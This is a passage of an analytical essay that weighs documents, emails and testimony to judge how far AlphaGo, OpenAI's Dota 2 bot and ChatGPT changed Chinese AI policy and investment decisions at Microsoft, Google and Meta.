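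Go originated in China, so AlphaGo's victories could hurt national pride in a way a better translation program would not. Ding suggested that this may be why censors blocked coverage of the Ke Jie match, and that Chinese leaders may have learned to associate AI with great-power status.

### The documents in date order

If AlphaGo redirected Chinese policy, documents from before and after the Seoul match should differ. The table lists the main documents, with the matches and the first American report for comparison. Most of the dates come from Ding. The entry for Guangdong's plan comes from Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), and the one for the September meeting comes from a notice on Fudan University's website, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). A megaproject is a state research programme that usually combines large grants with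 other support, such as tax credits.

| Date | Document or event | Place of AI in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | State Council guidance on "Internet Plus", a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy | One item among several |
| February 2016 | Guangdong province's plan for intelligent manufacturing | Part of factory automation |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| May 2016 | Three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan from four central agencies | The main subject |
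| July 2016 | List of 15 science megaprojects for 2030 | Not on the list |
| 1 September 2016 | Experts meet at the Chinese Academy of Engineering to plan "AI 2.0" | The main subject |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three AI reports | |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" joins the megaprojects | The sixteenth project |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | |
| 8 July 2017 | State Council completes the 2017 AI plan | The main subject |

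The State Council had an AI policy before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In its 2015 guidance, it called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technologies, according to *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), a policy proposal by Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. Researchers had noticed by that December, when the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence held a forum on "Internet Plus" and AI, as listed in its programme, *中国人工智能学会2015年“互联网+人工智能”论坛日程安排* (2015).

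The four agencies that issued the three-year plan in May 2016, two months after the match, wrote in its opening lines that they were carrying out the 2015 guidance. They had probably started work before March, since four agencies rarely agree on a three-year plan in two months. The match may have led them to finish sooner or aim higher.

The list of megaprojects is harder to reconcile with the professors' account. Four months after the match, the government chose 15 fields for large research programmes lasting until 2030. They included quantum communication, cybersecurity and neuroscience, but not AI. If officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy, this did not change the list. They may have settled it before March and not wanted to reopen it. Some of the chosen projects, such as those on big data, robotics and brain-inspired computing, also overlapped with AI, so AI research could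 still receive funding through them.

### When the drafting began

Work on a long-term AI strategy had formally begun by 1 September 2016. According to a Fudan University notice, the science ministry had commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to write a strategy for leading AI development by 2030. The notice attributes approval of the idea to "the governor of China", presumably a clumsy translation of a phrase for the national leadership. The experts planned to cover AI based on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and unmanned systems. The State Council's plan, issued ten months later, had the same five priorities and target year.

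This weakens the argument from the timing of Ke Jie's defeat. He lost his first game almost nine months after the experts met, when the plan's main themes and time horizon were already set. The Wuzhen match could have affected only the last weeks of drafting, for example by persuading leaders to give the plan more publicity.

It is less clear whether the academy first proposed AI 2.0 before or after the Seoul match, though somebody must have put the idea to the leadership before September. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, gave the academy's reasoning but no start date. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* describes a later paper by Chinese scientists, many of whom had worked on the plan, and gives the plan's period as 2015–2030. This may mean that the scientists traced the plan's origins to 2015, before the match. But the date could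 equally refer to the Internet Plus guidance or to a planning period, so it is only weak evidence that the proposal came before the match.

The uncertainty also affects the two professors' testimony. An adviser who joined in September 2016, as Fudan's Professor Feng did, would have known only secondhand why the leadership approved the work. If the professors had helped write the original proposal, their account would deserve much more weight.

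Pan Yunhe, who wrote the AI 2.0 article, had been the academy's executive vice president until 2014, so he was well placed to know what it wanted. An appendix to a notice from the Ministry of Education (2018) lists him as head of the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee. The State Council had called for a strategic advisory committee in its 2017 plan.

In the article, Pan mentioned AlphaGo as one of several breakthroughs that had raised expectations. But he argued that AI advances mainly because the world around it changes, and less because of research. He listed four such changes: the spread of the internet and sensors, growing demand from cities and industry, new goals for researchers, and more data. Pan had a professional interest in some of the proposals. One of the five priorities was combining text, images, sound and video, which he called cross-media intelligence, and he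 cited a 2008 paper he had co-written on it. The academy did not get this idea from AlphaGo, though AlphaGo may have helped it win attention for the idea.

### What the State Council wrote

The 2017 AI plan does not mention AlphaGo or Go. AlphaGo's main learning method, deep reinforcement learning, appears once, in a list of nine topics in machine-learning theory. English readers could easily miss it, because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the term as "deep intensive learning". If officials had drawn a technical lesson from AlphaGo, we would expect reinforcement learning to be more prominent.

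The omission of AlphaGo is weaker evidence about the drafters' motives, because an official who had AlphaGo in mind could have written the same text. The State Council did not name any other company's AI system either, and a government announcing that it intended to lead the world had little reason to publicize Google's success.

In DigiChina's translation, the State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and noted that developed countries were introducing more plans and strategies for it. It also listed China's three-year plan of May 2016 among the foundations the country already had. These passages are better evidence that foreign policies and earlier Chinese ones influenced the 2017 plan than that a Go match did.

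The goals of the two plans give little sign that the government had become more impatient. In the three-year plan, the four agencies aimed for China's AI technology and industry to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018. The State Council aimed to match the world's most advanced level by 2020. The 2020 goal may be more demanding, so the later date does not prove that officials had lowered their ambitions. The State Council clearly planned further ahead, adding goals for 2025 and 2030.

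The two plans also set fairly similar industry targets. The four agencies wanted an AI market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018, while the State Council wanted a core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020. Because the first figure measures a market and the second an industry's output, the higher target does not necessarily show greater ambition.

### Provincial plans before the national one

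Local governments had begun even earlier. Zeng cited a count by the Chinese research firm Yiou, which found that ten provincial governments issued 11 AI plans in 2015 and seven issued nine in 2016. In total, 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments had issued 20 plans before 2017. Zeng concluded that the State Council had raised existing local initiatives to the national level, rather than starting a new policy for the provinces to follow.

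All 11 plans from 2015 predate the Seoul match. Yiou's total for 2016 covers the whole year, so some of those nine plans could be reactions to the match. But the number of new plans fell slightly that year, which we would not expect if AlphaGo had set off a rush among provincial leaders, though they may have needed more time to respond. All 14 governments issued further plans after the State Council's announcement, but by then they could also hope for support from Beijing.

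Many of these later plans continued or modified earlier ones. Zeng called this putting old wine in a new bottle, and explained that provinces could get benefits from the central government for things they were already doing. Suppose a province had planned to spend 1 billion yuan on robotics over three years. If it put the same programme into a new AI plan in 2018 and Beijing paid 200 million of the cost, the announced AI spending would be 1 billion, but total public spending would rise by at most 200 million, and not at all if the province used Beijing's money to replace its own.

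Provincial targets are an even worse guide to spending. Zeng found that the 2020 targets of 11 provincial governments for their core AI industries added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the State Council's national target. One widely cited estimate put the entire industry at only 57 billion yuan in 2019. The provinces were competing for the same companies and specialists, and each had an incentive to announce a large figure.

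Zeng's account depends on a broad definition of an AI plan. His main example of early local action, Guangdong's plan of February 2016, was about intelligent manufacturing, and he dated the first provincial AI plans to 2009, well before deep learning became popular. A stricter definition would leave fewer than 20 plans before 2017. Even if all 20 count, they show that provinces acted first but don't explain why the State Council followed them in 2017, and AlphaGo could still be part of the reason.

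### The White House reports

American policy is another possible trigger. Baidu searches for AI jumped again in October 2016, when the Obama administration published the first of its three AI reports. Those reports are also a more obvious model for a government plan than a board game is, and Ding noted that some analysts saw similarities between them and the 2017 AI plan.

Chinese officials had reacted to American announcements before AlphaGo became famous. In 2014, the US Department of Defense announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to preserve America's military lead through new technology. According to Ding, the Chinese military then revised its own approach to invest more in AI. He took such cases as evidence that China used American strategy as a reference point. But he warned that American analysts may too readily assume that others interpret events as they would.

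The claim that the White House reports started work on the Chinese strategy fails a hoop test, because the academy's experts had met on 1 September 2016, about six weeks before the first report came out on 12 October. The reports may still have influenced the text or helped AI get onto the list of megaprojects. AI was missing from that list in July 2016 and joined it in February 2017, and the White House published its reports in between.

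If the Seoul match led the science ministry to commission the strategy, the White House reports might have done so without it, but later. Drafting took 310 days, from the experts' September meeting to the finished plan. If the experts had met on the day of the first American report and worked at the same speed, they would have finished in mid-August 2017, about six weeks later than they did. But the ministry might have needed time to react. The experts met 170 days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. With the same delay after the American report, the plan would have been ready in early February 2018, seven months later than it was.

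On these assumptions, AlphaGo brought the plan forward by six weeks to seven months. The effect on spending could be smaller still, because China's parliament approves the central budget each March. A plan issued in August 2017 would have come well before the 2018 budget, though one issued in February 2018 might have missed it. If the American reports would not have had the same effect as AlphaGo, the plan could have come much later, or not at all.

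### The science ministry and other advocates

The science ministry had its own reasons for wanting a national plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Triolo and Webster judged that the 2017 plan was "clearly driven by" this ministry, whose influence was declining, and by related science agencies. Four agencies had shared responsibility for the 2016 three-year plan, but the State Council put the office implementing the 2017 plan inside the science ministry. Ding pointed out that the 2017 plan, though otherwise comprehensive, did not mention the other three agencies.

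The ministry could have used AlphaGo as a pretext for a plan that would restore some of its influence. It had commissioned the academy's strategy, and it gained an office from the resulting plan. But it had this motive before the match, so the motive alone cannot explain why the plan succeeded when it did. An earlier rejected proposal, like the failed American education bills before Sputnik, would be better evidence. The omission of AI from the July 2016 megaprojects might count, but only if someone had proposed including it and leaders had refused.

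Deng reported that the heads of Baidu and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, also called for a national strategy at the annual political meetings in Beijing in March 2016. The meetings opened a few days before AlphaGo's first game against Lee and closed the day after its last, so the two men could have prepared their appeals before the match or made them in response to it. Dated copies of their submissions would show which happened.

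Deng's own proposal, which appeared soon after the match, comes close to showing an advocate using AlphaGo to win attention. It opens with the 4–1 result and ends with a call for a "top-level design" for Chinese AI. Deng also wanted China to create its own version of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and to show the determination that had produced the country's nuclear bombs and first satellite.

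Most of the evidence in between comes from other research. For example, Deng described a standard test in which programs identify objects in photographs. The best program's error rate had fallen from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 3.08 percent in February 2016, below the human rate of 5.1 percent. These advances used deep neural networks, as AlphaGo did, and had already drawn large companies into the field. They contributed to both AlphaGo and Chinese researchers' enthusiasm. Without the match, Deng would have needed a different opening but could have made most of the same argument.

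The plan's contents also reflect bargaining within the government. In the same co-authored analysis, Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus and argued that officials had included some passages to satisfy other parts of the bureaucracy. He also warned against dismissing it as a paper exercise, because drafting such a plan uses up political capital and he expected considerable resources to follow. A match could have helped officials agree on the plan even if the text doesn't mention it.

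### Testing three claims about AlphaGo

The claim that AlphaGo started Chinese AI policy fails a hoop test, because the State Council had already called for breakthroughs in AI in 2015 and provinces had issued their own plans. Ding also rejected the idea that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. This is consistent with his calling the match a turning point, since a government can have a policy for years before an event persuades it to take the subject more seriously.

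Those who think AlphaGo was important can therefore reply that the earlier plans were too small to matter, because AI was one part of a policy about the internet and Guangdong was mainly interested in factories. Ding's account partly supports this view. He found that earlier long-term science plans had not made AI an explicit priority and that the government had not funded it substantially. The premier mentioned AI in the government's annual work report for the first time in 2017, and Xi Jinping mentioned it at the Communist Party's congress that October.

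This is a good answer to the argument that AlphaGo changed nothing because AI plans already existed. It also changes the claim from AlphaGo starting the policy to AlphaGo raising AI's rank among the government's priorities. The revised claim passes its hoop test, because AI ranked lower before the match than it did a year or so later. The White House reports and the science ministry's campaign would pass the same test as explanations for at least part of the rise.

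The professors' testimony is the strongest evidence that AlphaGo raised AI's rank. It would be stronger if we knew their names, when they joined the work and which officials had changed their minds. The professors also worked in a field that stood to gain from the story. The omission of AI from the July 2016 list counts against an immediate change at the top, though not against a slower one. AlphaGo probably helped to raise AI's rank, but the evidence does not show that it mattered more than the other causes.

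The third claim, that AlphaGo sped up a plan already in preparation, could be true of either central plan. For the three-year plan of May 2016, the claim passes the hoop test if officials had begun work before March, and they probably had. For the State Council's plan, it depends on when the academy began its proposal, which is unknown. If the academy began in 2015, AlphaGo may have hastened the approval. If it began in April 2016, there was no plan to speed up, and AlphaGo may have prompted the proposal itself, which would be a larger effect. A smoking gun would be a timetable written before the match that set a later completion date, but no such timetable is public.

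Even if AlphaGo made AI a higher priority or sped up the plan, it may not have added much spending. The State Council wanted one new AI megaproject alongside AI research that other programmes were already funding. Ding noted that some critics regard megaprojects as relabelled existing programmes. He also reported some allocations, including 2.78 billion yuan for smart manufacturing projects in 2016 and 5.28 billion in the 2017 infrastructure budget for Internet Plus and emerging industries. Neither figure covers AI alone, and neither has a comparable figure from before the match.

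### The records that would decide

The most useful document would be the academy's original AI 2.0 proposal, with its date and any comments that leaders wrote on it. If a version from 2015 had the same five priorities, the match could at most have helped the academy win approval or win it sooner. If the first version dated from the spring of 2016 and opened with AlphaGo, that would be strong evidence that the match prompted the proposal, especially if a leader's comment gave the same reason.

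Drafts of the megaproject list would show whether officials had considered AI before July 2016. If they had rejected it in January and again in June, the Seoul match had not changed their minds, and events between June and September become more important. If nobody had proposed it, its absence from the list is much weaker evidence about the match's effect.

To study spending, a researcher would need the science ministry's AI budget requests and final allocations from 2015 to 2018, with AI defined the same way throughout. The 2016 request would be especially valuable because the ministry would have prepared it before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

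## Company emails, testimony and recollections

The drafts that would settle the Chinese case remain secret, but two American lawsuits have made public some of the equivalent documents from Microsoft and OpenAI. One important Microsoft email became public in 2024, during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Many more followed in 2026, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. In these emails, executives discuss AI demonstrations while deciding how much to spend.

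### Why a dated email outranks a memory

Emails written when a company made a decision are usually better evidence of its reasons than interviews given years later, when executives know what happened next and may credit a famous event for a decision that had other causes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an executive has an 80 percent chance of crediting a showcase in a later interview if the company reacted to it, and a 50 percent chance if it did not. Starting from even odds, such an interview raises the probability that the showcase mattered to only 62 percent. Few executives write down their reasons at the time, so suppose the chances of finding an email in which one credits the showcase are 30 percent and 5 percent. That email would raise the probability to 86 percent, because the chance of finding one depends much more on whether the company reacted.

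As evidence, sworn testimony falls between company emails and unsworn recollections. Witnesses can be punished for lying but not for misremembering, and many have a stake in the case. Satya Nadella, for example, testified in 2026 as chief executive of a company that Musk was suing. Recollections by unnamed people, like the two advisers who credited AlphaGo with China's plan, are harder to weigh because nobody can check what they saw. Anything DeepMind staff later said about GPT-3 also needs checking against documents from 2020.

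Court exhibits can also be incomplete. Most of the four-page Microsoft email released in 2024 is redacted. When GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case in early 2026, the loss Microsoft had expected on a deal with OpenAI was still redacted. A version released that May included the figure.

Litigants also choose what to file. GeekWire described the exhibits as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Neither side was trying to document reactions to AlphaGo, so the absence of such reactions from the exhibits is only weak evidence that there were none.

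Published copies of the same email do not always match. A comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, points out that one sentence by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever differs between the court's copy and OpenAI's. News reports can add errors. Sherwood News corrected its article *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), which had attributed a quotation to the wrong Microsoft executive.

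An email to a superior may also be a request for money, which gives the writer a reason to make a competitor look threatening. One way to check for this is to compare the email with what the same person wrote earlier when arguing for something else, which is possible with Microsoft's emails.

### Microsoft turns OpenAI down

Between 2016 and 2019, Microsoft was a supplier and possible funder of OpenAI, and a rival of Google. Its reaction to OpenAI's Dota 2 bot therefore shows whether the demonstration attracted money to OpenAI, while its reaction to Google is better evidence of how a demonstration affects a competitor.

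In 2016, Microsoft agreed to sell OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million. It expected to lose $15 million over three years, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, but OpenAI was using the computing twice as fast as planned.

Musk asked for much more in June 2017, two months before the Dota 2 showcase. According to GeekWire, he proposed to Nadella that Microsoft supply 10,000 servers for the project, and came away thinking it probably would. On 11 August, the day the bot beat Dendi, Nadella congratulated Altman. Altman soon asked for about $300 million of computing at list prices to train bots for the full team game, though OpenAI could pay for only part of it.

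Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, reported that the deal would lose about $150 million, ten times the expected loss on the first deal, and called it a non-starter. He told Nadella that to justify such numbers, Microsoft would need at least $500 million in extra revenue that it could not get more efficiently elsewhere, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*.

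Microsoft also had doubts about this kind of showcase. Its publicity staff understood from Nadella's earlier guidance that the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander worried they were taking the guidance too literally. He expected an association with Altman and Musk to help Azure, and would have accepted a modest loss as a marketing expense.

Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35–50 million in computing that OpenAI wanted. Nadella had congratulated OpenAI on the showcase, but it brought in no new money from Microsoft. OpenAI instead bought the computing for Dota 2 from Google, which owned DeepMind.

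The executives returned to the subject in January 2018. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams or its other partners, but complained that Microsoft learned nothing from the work. Musk had been telling people that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in general AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical". Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

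They also made different guesses about why OpenAI wanted to beat human champions. Shum thought DeepMind's example had perhaps inspired Altman. If so, one demonstration led to another. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, thought the purpose was to support Musk's warnings about the power of AI.

Microsoft's executives feared losing OpenAI to Amazon, which had supplied its computing before Microsoft did. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave, criticise Azure and then share a big innovation with a competitor. Scott noted that OpenAI was recruiting well and quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, but doubted that its goodwill alone was worth the price. The Dota 2 win had probably added to that credibility, so it may have made Microsoft more reluctant to lose OpenAI, even if it did not persuade Microsoft to pay.

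### What changed Scott's mind

Seventeen months later, Scott reversed his position in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email sent to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June (Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, another Google laboratory, competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt", and called his dismissiveness a mistake. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* took the stunts to mean AlphaGo, but Scott also named OpenAI, so he probably had Dota 2 in mind too.

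He started to take the laboratories more seriously when they used their infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. His main example was BERT, which Google had designed and published. Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version, with 340 million parameters, because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft could train the model, Google had had a year to put it into products and work on bigger ones.

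Scott could already see the results in Google's products. Search had jumped by 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's autocomplete was becoming "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

The email does not show that Microsoft ignored what competitors revealed, because Search, Gmail and BERT were all public. But unlike a victory at Go, Google's products gave Microsoft something it could measure, in a market where the two companies competed for users. Microsoft's attempt to copy BERT also showed Scott how far behind his own company was, which no audience for BERT or the Go victory could have seen.

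Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI rather than bet so heavily on OpenAI, according to Nadella's deposition, which GeekWire read. Scott was writing to persuade, so he had a reason to stress Google's lead. But his admission that he had been dismissive matches what he wrote in January 2018, and poor infrastructure reflected badly on a company whose technology he oversaw, although it was also an argument for spending more on that infrastructure.

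Most of the email is still redacted, so it is unclear whether he cited other demonstrations. The released passages do not mention GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019.

Confino (2024) reported in Fortune that the exchange would "kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment, but earlier emails suggest it came too late to start the deal. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he was working on moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. In March 2019, he wrote that OpenAI was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, but did not name the investor. When Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, he said it explained why he wanted "to do this". He evidently already favoured the deal, and the email gave him a better case for it.

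Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. Nadella testified that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. He testified after ChatGPT had made that judgement look excellent, so he had good reason to emphasise it. But his explanation is compatible with Scott's email. Microsoft wanted to spend because Google was ahead, and it chose OpenAI for its research.

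Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI was probably not all additional spending. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so the deal took scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Gates's alternative would have cost money too, but the exhibits do not include a budget for it.

### Did the games build the infrastructure?

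Scott's explanation could support the view that game showcases mattered. He wrote that the laboratories had reused infrastructure they had already built. If they built it for Go and Dota 2, the games helped produce the language models that later frightened Microsoft.

The argument is strongest for OpenAI. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that each Dota 2 experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs (the main chips for training neural networks) within two months. In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000. OpenAI later wrote that it discovered through its work on Dota 2 that it needed far more computing power than it had imagined.

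But Sutskever made both requests before the bot appeared on stage. OpenAI needed the chips to train the bot, and would have needed them even if it had done so in private. The showcase itself could have led to the infrastructure only if the publicity brought in money or people that the project would otherwise have lacked.

Musk responded to the win, and perhaps to the publicity. That night he wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the match "the triggering event". Six weeks of negotiations over a for-profit company followed. But Musk had already suggested in July that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, so the win affected the timing more than the idea. Both attempts to raise money straight after the showcase failed. Microsoft turned down Altman's request for computing, and the for-profit talks collapsed in September.

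Google's investment in computing hardware seems to have come before AlphaGo rather than because of it. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. If he was right, AlphaGo used about a twentieth of the GPUs Google Brain already had. Sutskever had worked at Google, but he gave these estimates while asking Musk for more chips, so they may be too high. BERT also came from Google's language researchers rather than from the AlphaGo team.

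The Dota 2 showcase may still have been one of several causes of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. By improving OpenAI's reputation, it may have helped the lab recruit researchers and keep Microsoft interested until OpenAI had language models to offer. But Scott's email is strong evidence against the simpler claim that watching a machine win a game persuaded Microsoft to compete.

### What OpenAI feared about DeepMind

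OpenAI's founders were reacting to a competitor from the start. In May 2015, five months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Altman wrote to Musk, suggesting that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI announced its founding that December, while DeepMind was still keeping AlphaGo's win private. The claim that AlphaGo's victories led to the founding of OpenAI therefore fails a hoop test, though earlier DeepMind work, such as its Atari-playing program, could have contributed.

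The emails that follow mostly discuss Google's money, staff and computers.

| Date | Writer | What worried the writer | How the writer could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk | How much Google and Facebook were spending | Not stated |
| December 2015 | Altman | DeepMind was about to make large offers to OpenAI's recruits | Private information |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's progress, talent and resources | Not stated |
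| July 2017 | Sutskever | How many chips Google and Facebook had | Published papers and his own estimates |
| January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tesla | Google's share of conference papers and DeepMind's running costs | Public conference data; no source for the costs |

Private information had the clearest effect on spending. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day, and suggested raising pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in February that OpenAI had raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch. This is nearly conclusive evidence that one laboratory spent more because of another, although no demonstration was involved.

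Google's and Facebook's budgets affected what OpenAI announced even more than what it spent. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside them, so he wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not. His contributions eventually came to an estimated $38–44 million, according to GeekWire.

The February 2016 emails are the most likely to be a reaction to AlphaGo. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was obviously making major progress, and he told Brockman to offer recruits more money. DeepMind had published the Fan Hui result a few weeks earlier, and the Seoul match was a few weeks away. Musk did not name AlphaGo, though he may have had it in mind, and he attributed the progress to DeepMind's talent. He had also been an early investor in DeepMind, so he may have known more than the public did.

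The next email in the compilation, from Brockman to Musk, is dated 21 March 2016, six days after the Seoul match ended. It is about questions from a magazine and does not mention AlphaGo. If the match had transformed OpenAI's plans, we might expect some sign of it in that month's emails, but lawyers chose the emails in this compilation for a dispute about something else.

AlphaGo came up in an exchange in January 2018, after Karpathy sent Musk a chart showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20–30 each. Musk concluded that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman objected that paper counts were a poor measure. He listed only two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years, AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo) and OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. He wrote that AlphaGo and Dota 2 had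 validated OpenAI's plan to train programs by having them play against themselves.

This is confirmation as defined earlier, because OpenAI was already using the method. Brockman was also trying to keep a donor who was threatening to leave, which gave him a reason to choose a measure on which OpenAI did well. Musk was not persuaded and left the board in February. Karpathy had estimated that DeepMind might be spending around $500 million a year and recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his employer, to pay for research on a similar scale.

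Another government's reaction could also be used to argue for spending. On 21 July 2017, a day after China released its AI plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about it and suggested it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018. They had discussed that change the week before, so China's plan strengthened a case they were already making.

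### Google's "code red"

Google already had a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. The company had offered LaMDA to a small number of people, according to *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that two Google researchers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT, but executives feared that releasing it could damage Google's reputation and search advertising. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, gave a similar account of Google's caution in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*.

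Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that ChatGPT's release led Google's managers to declare a "code red". Google reassigned staff from research, safety and other departments to AI products until its conference in May, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. One AI team was told in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, Fortune (2023) reported. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for several meetings and approved plans to add chatbot features to search.

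These reports are good evidence that ChatGPT changed what Google did, since the memo named ChatGPT and reporters had seen internal documents from the same weeks. But Google did not need ChatGPT to learn that chatbots could work, because it already had LaMDA. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google's language models were just as capable as OpenAI's, according to TechYes (2022). They had a reason to say this, because they were answering a question about whether Google had missed an opportunity.

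ChatGPT therefore confirmed what Google knew about the technology but made caution riskier. Dean had told the same meeting that Google had more reputation to lose by giving wrong answers than a small start-up did, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Before ChatGPT's release, Google could avoid that risk by waiting, but afterwards waiting might mean losing search users to a competitor. The release changed Google's view of its competitors, as in the earlier example of two companies watching the same broadcast.

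The evidence supports a change in priorities and timing more than a rise in total spending. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cited a report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users. Yet Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and its capital expenditure hardly changed that year. Google could move quickly because it already had the researchers and models, and could reassign staff from other work.

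Even Google's list of new products overstates its response to ChatGPT. A slide presentation that the New York Times reviewed showed that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, a panel of executives had reviewed plans for products expected in May, including the third version of an app for testing prototypes. Google is unlikely to have conceived all of these in two weeks. Kahn (2023) points out in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* that Pichai had declared Google an "A.I.-first" company in 2016. A product list from October 2022 would show which projects Google added or accelerated because of ChatGPT.

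### Money that was already on its way

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, but the emails show that the deal began before the release. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest that sum, Nadella wrote that he did not want it to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to IBM's decision to let a young Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers. Negotiations began that summer, according to GeekWire. In October, Musk complained to Altman about a news report that the talks were at an advanced stage.

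The claim that ChatGPT led Microsoft to start planning the investment therefore fails a hoop test. ChatGPT could still have increased the amount, sped up the signing or improved OpenAI's terms. A draft agreement from November 2022 would help separate these effects. Without the emails, an outsider could easily have attributed the whole $10 billion to ChatGPT.

Meta's purchase of AI chips raises the same problem, but the evidence is a recollection. In the April 2024 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg how he had known to buy Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, before the boom in chatbots. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had needed more chips for Reels, its short-video service, which was trying to catch up with TikTok. Reels had begun recommending videos from accounts that users did not follow, which increased the number of items the system had to choose from, from thousands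 to hundreds of millions. To avoid another shortage, he decided to order enough chips for Reels and Meta's other recommendations, and then to double the order.

On this account, a competitor's successful product prompted Meta's order by taking users' attention, much as Google's products had worried Scott. The order only coincided with ChatGPT. Zuckerberg expected to use the extra chips to train large models, probably for something to do with content. Meta therefore ordered about half the chips in case of a need that he had not yet identified.

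Zuckerberg may remember the decision as simpler than it was. Patel suggested the year, and Zuckerberg gave neither the date nor the size of the order. But he did not claim to have foreseen the chatbot boom and said the decision "came from being behind", which makes his account more believable.

An earlier interview supports part of Zuckerberg's account. Mellor (2022) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* on 14 October, nearly seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, that Zuckerberg had admitted missing the shift to AI-chosen content behind TikTok's success. This confirms that he had the motive at the time, but not that he doubled the chip order or that he did so before ChatGPT came out. Meta's dated purchase orders could settle both points.

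By Zuckerberg's account, ChatGPT did affect Meta. After ChatGPT and new image generators appeared, Meta set up a second AI group to build large models and put them into its products. It later invested more after concluding that even a good social assistant would need general intelligence. The new group could start with chips that Meta had bought for other reasons, so some of its early work required Meta to reassign existing chips rather than buy more.

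## GPT-3: estimates of how far it hurried other laboratories

None of the executives in those emails recorded how long they would have waited without a competitor's demonstration. But in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in 2022, Ben Cottier guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months. His 90 percent interval was 1 to 18 months, meaning he thought there was a 90 percent chance that the true figure was in that range.

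### How the study worked

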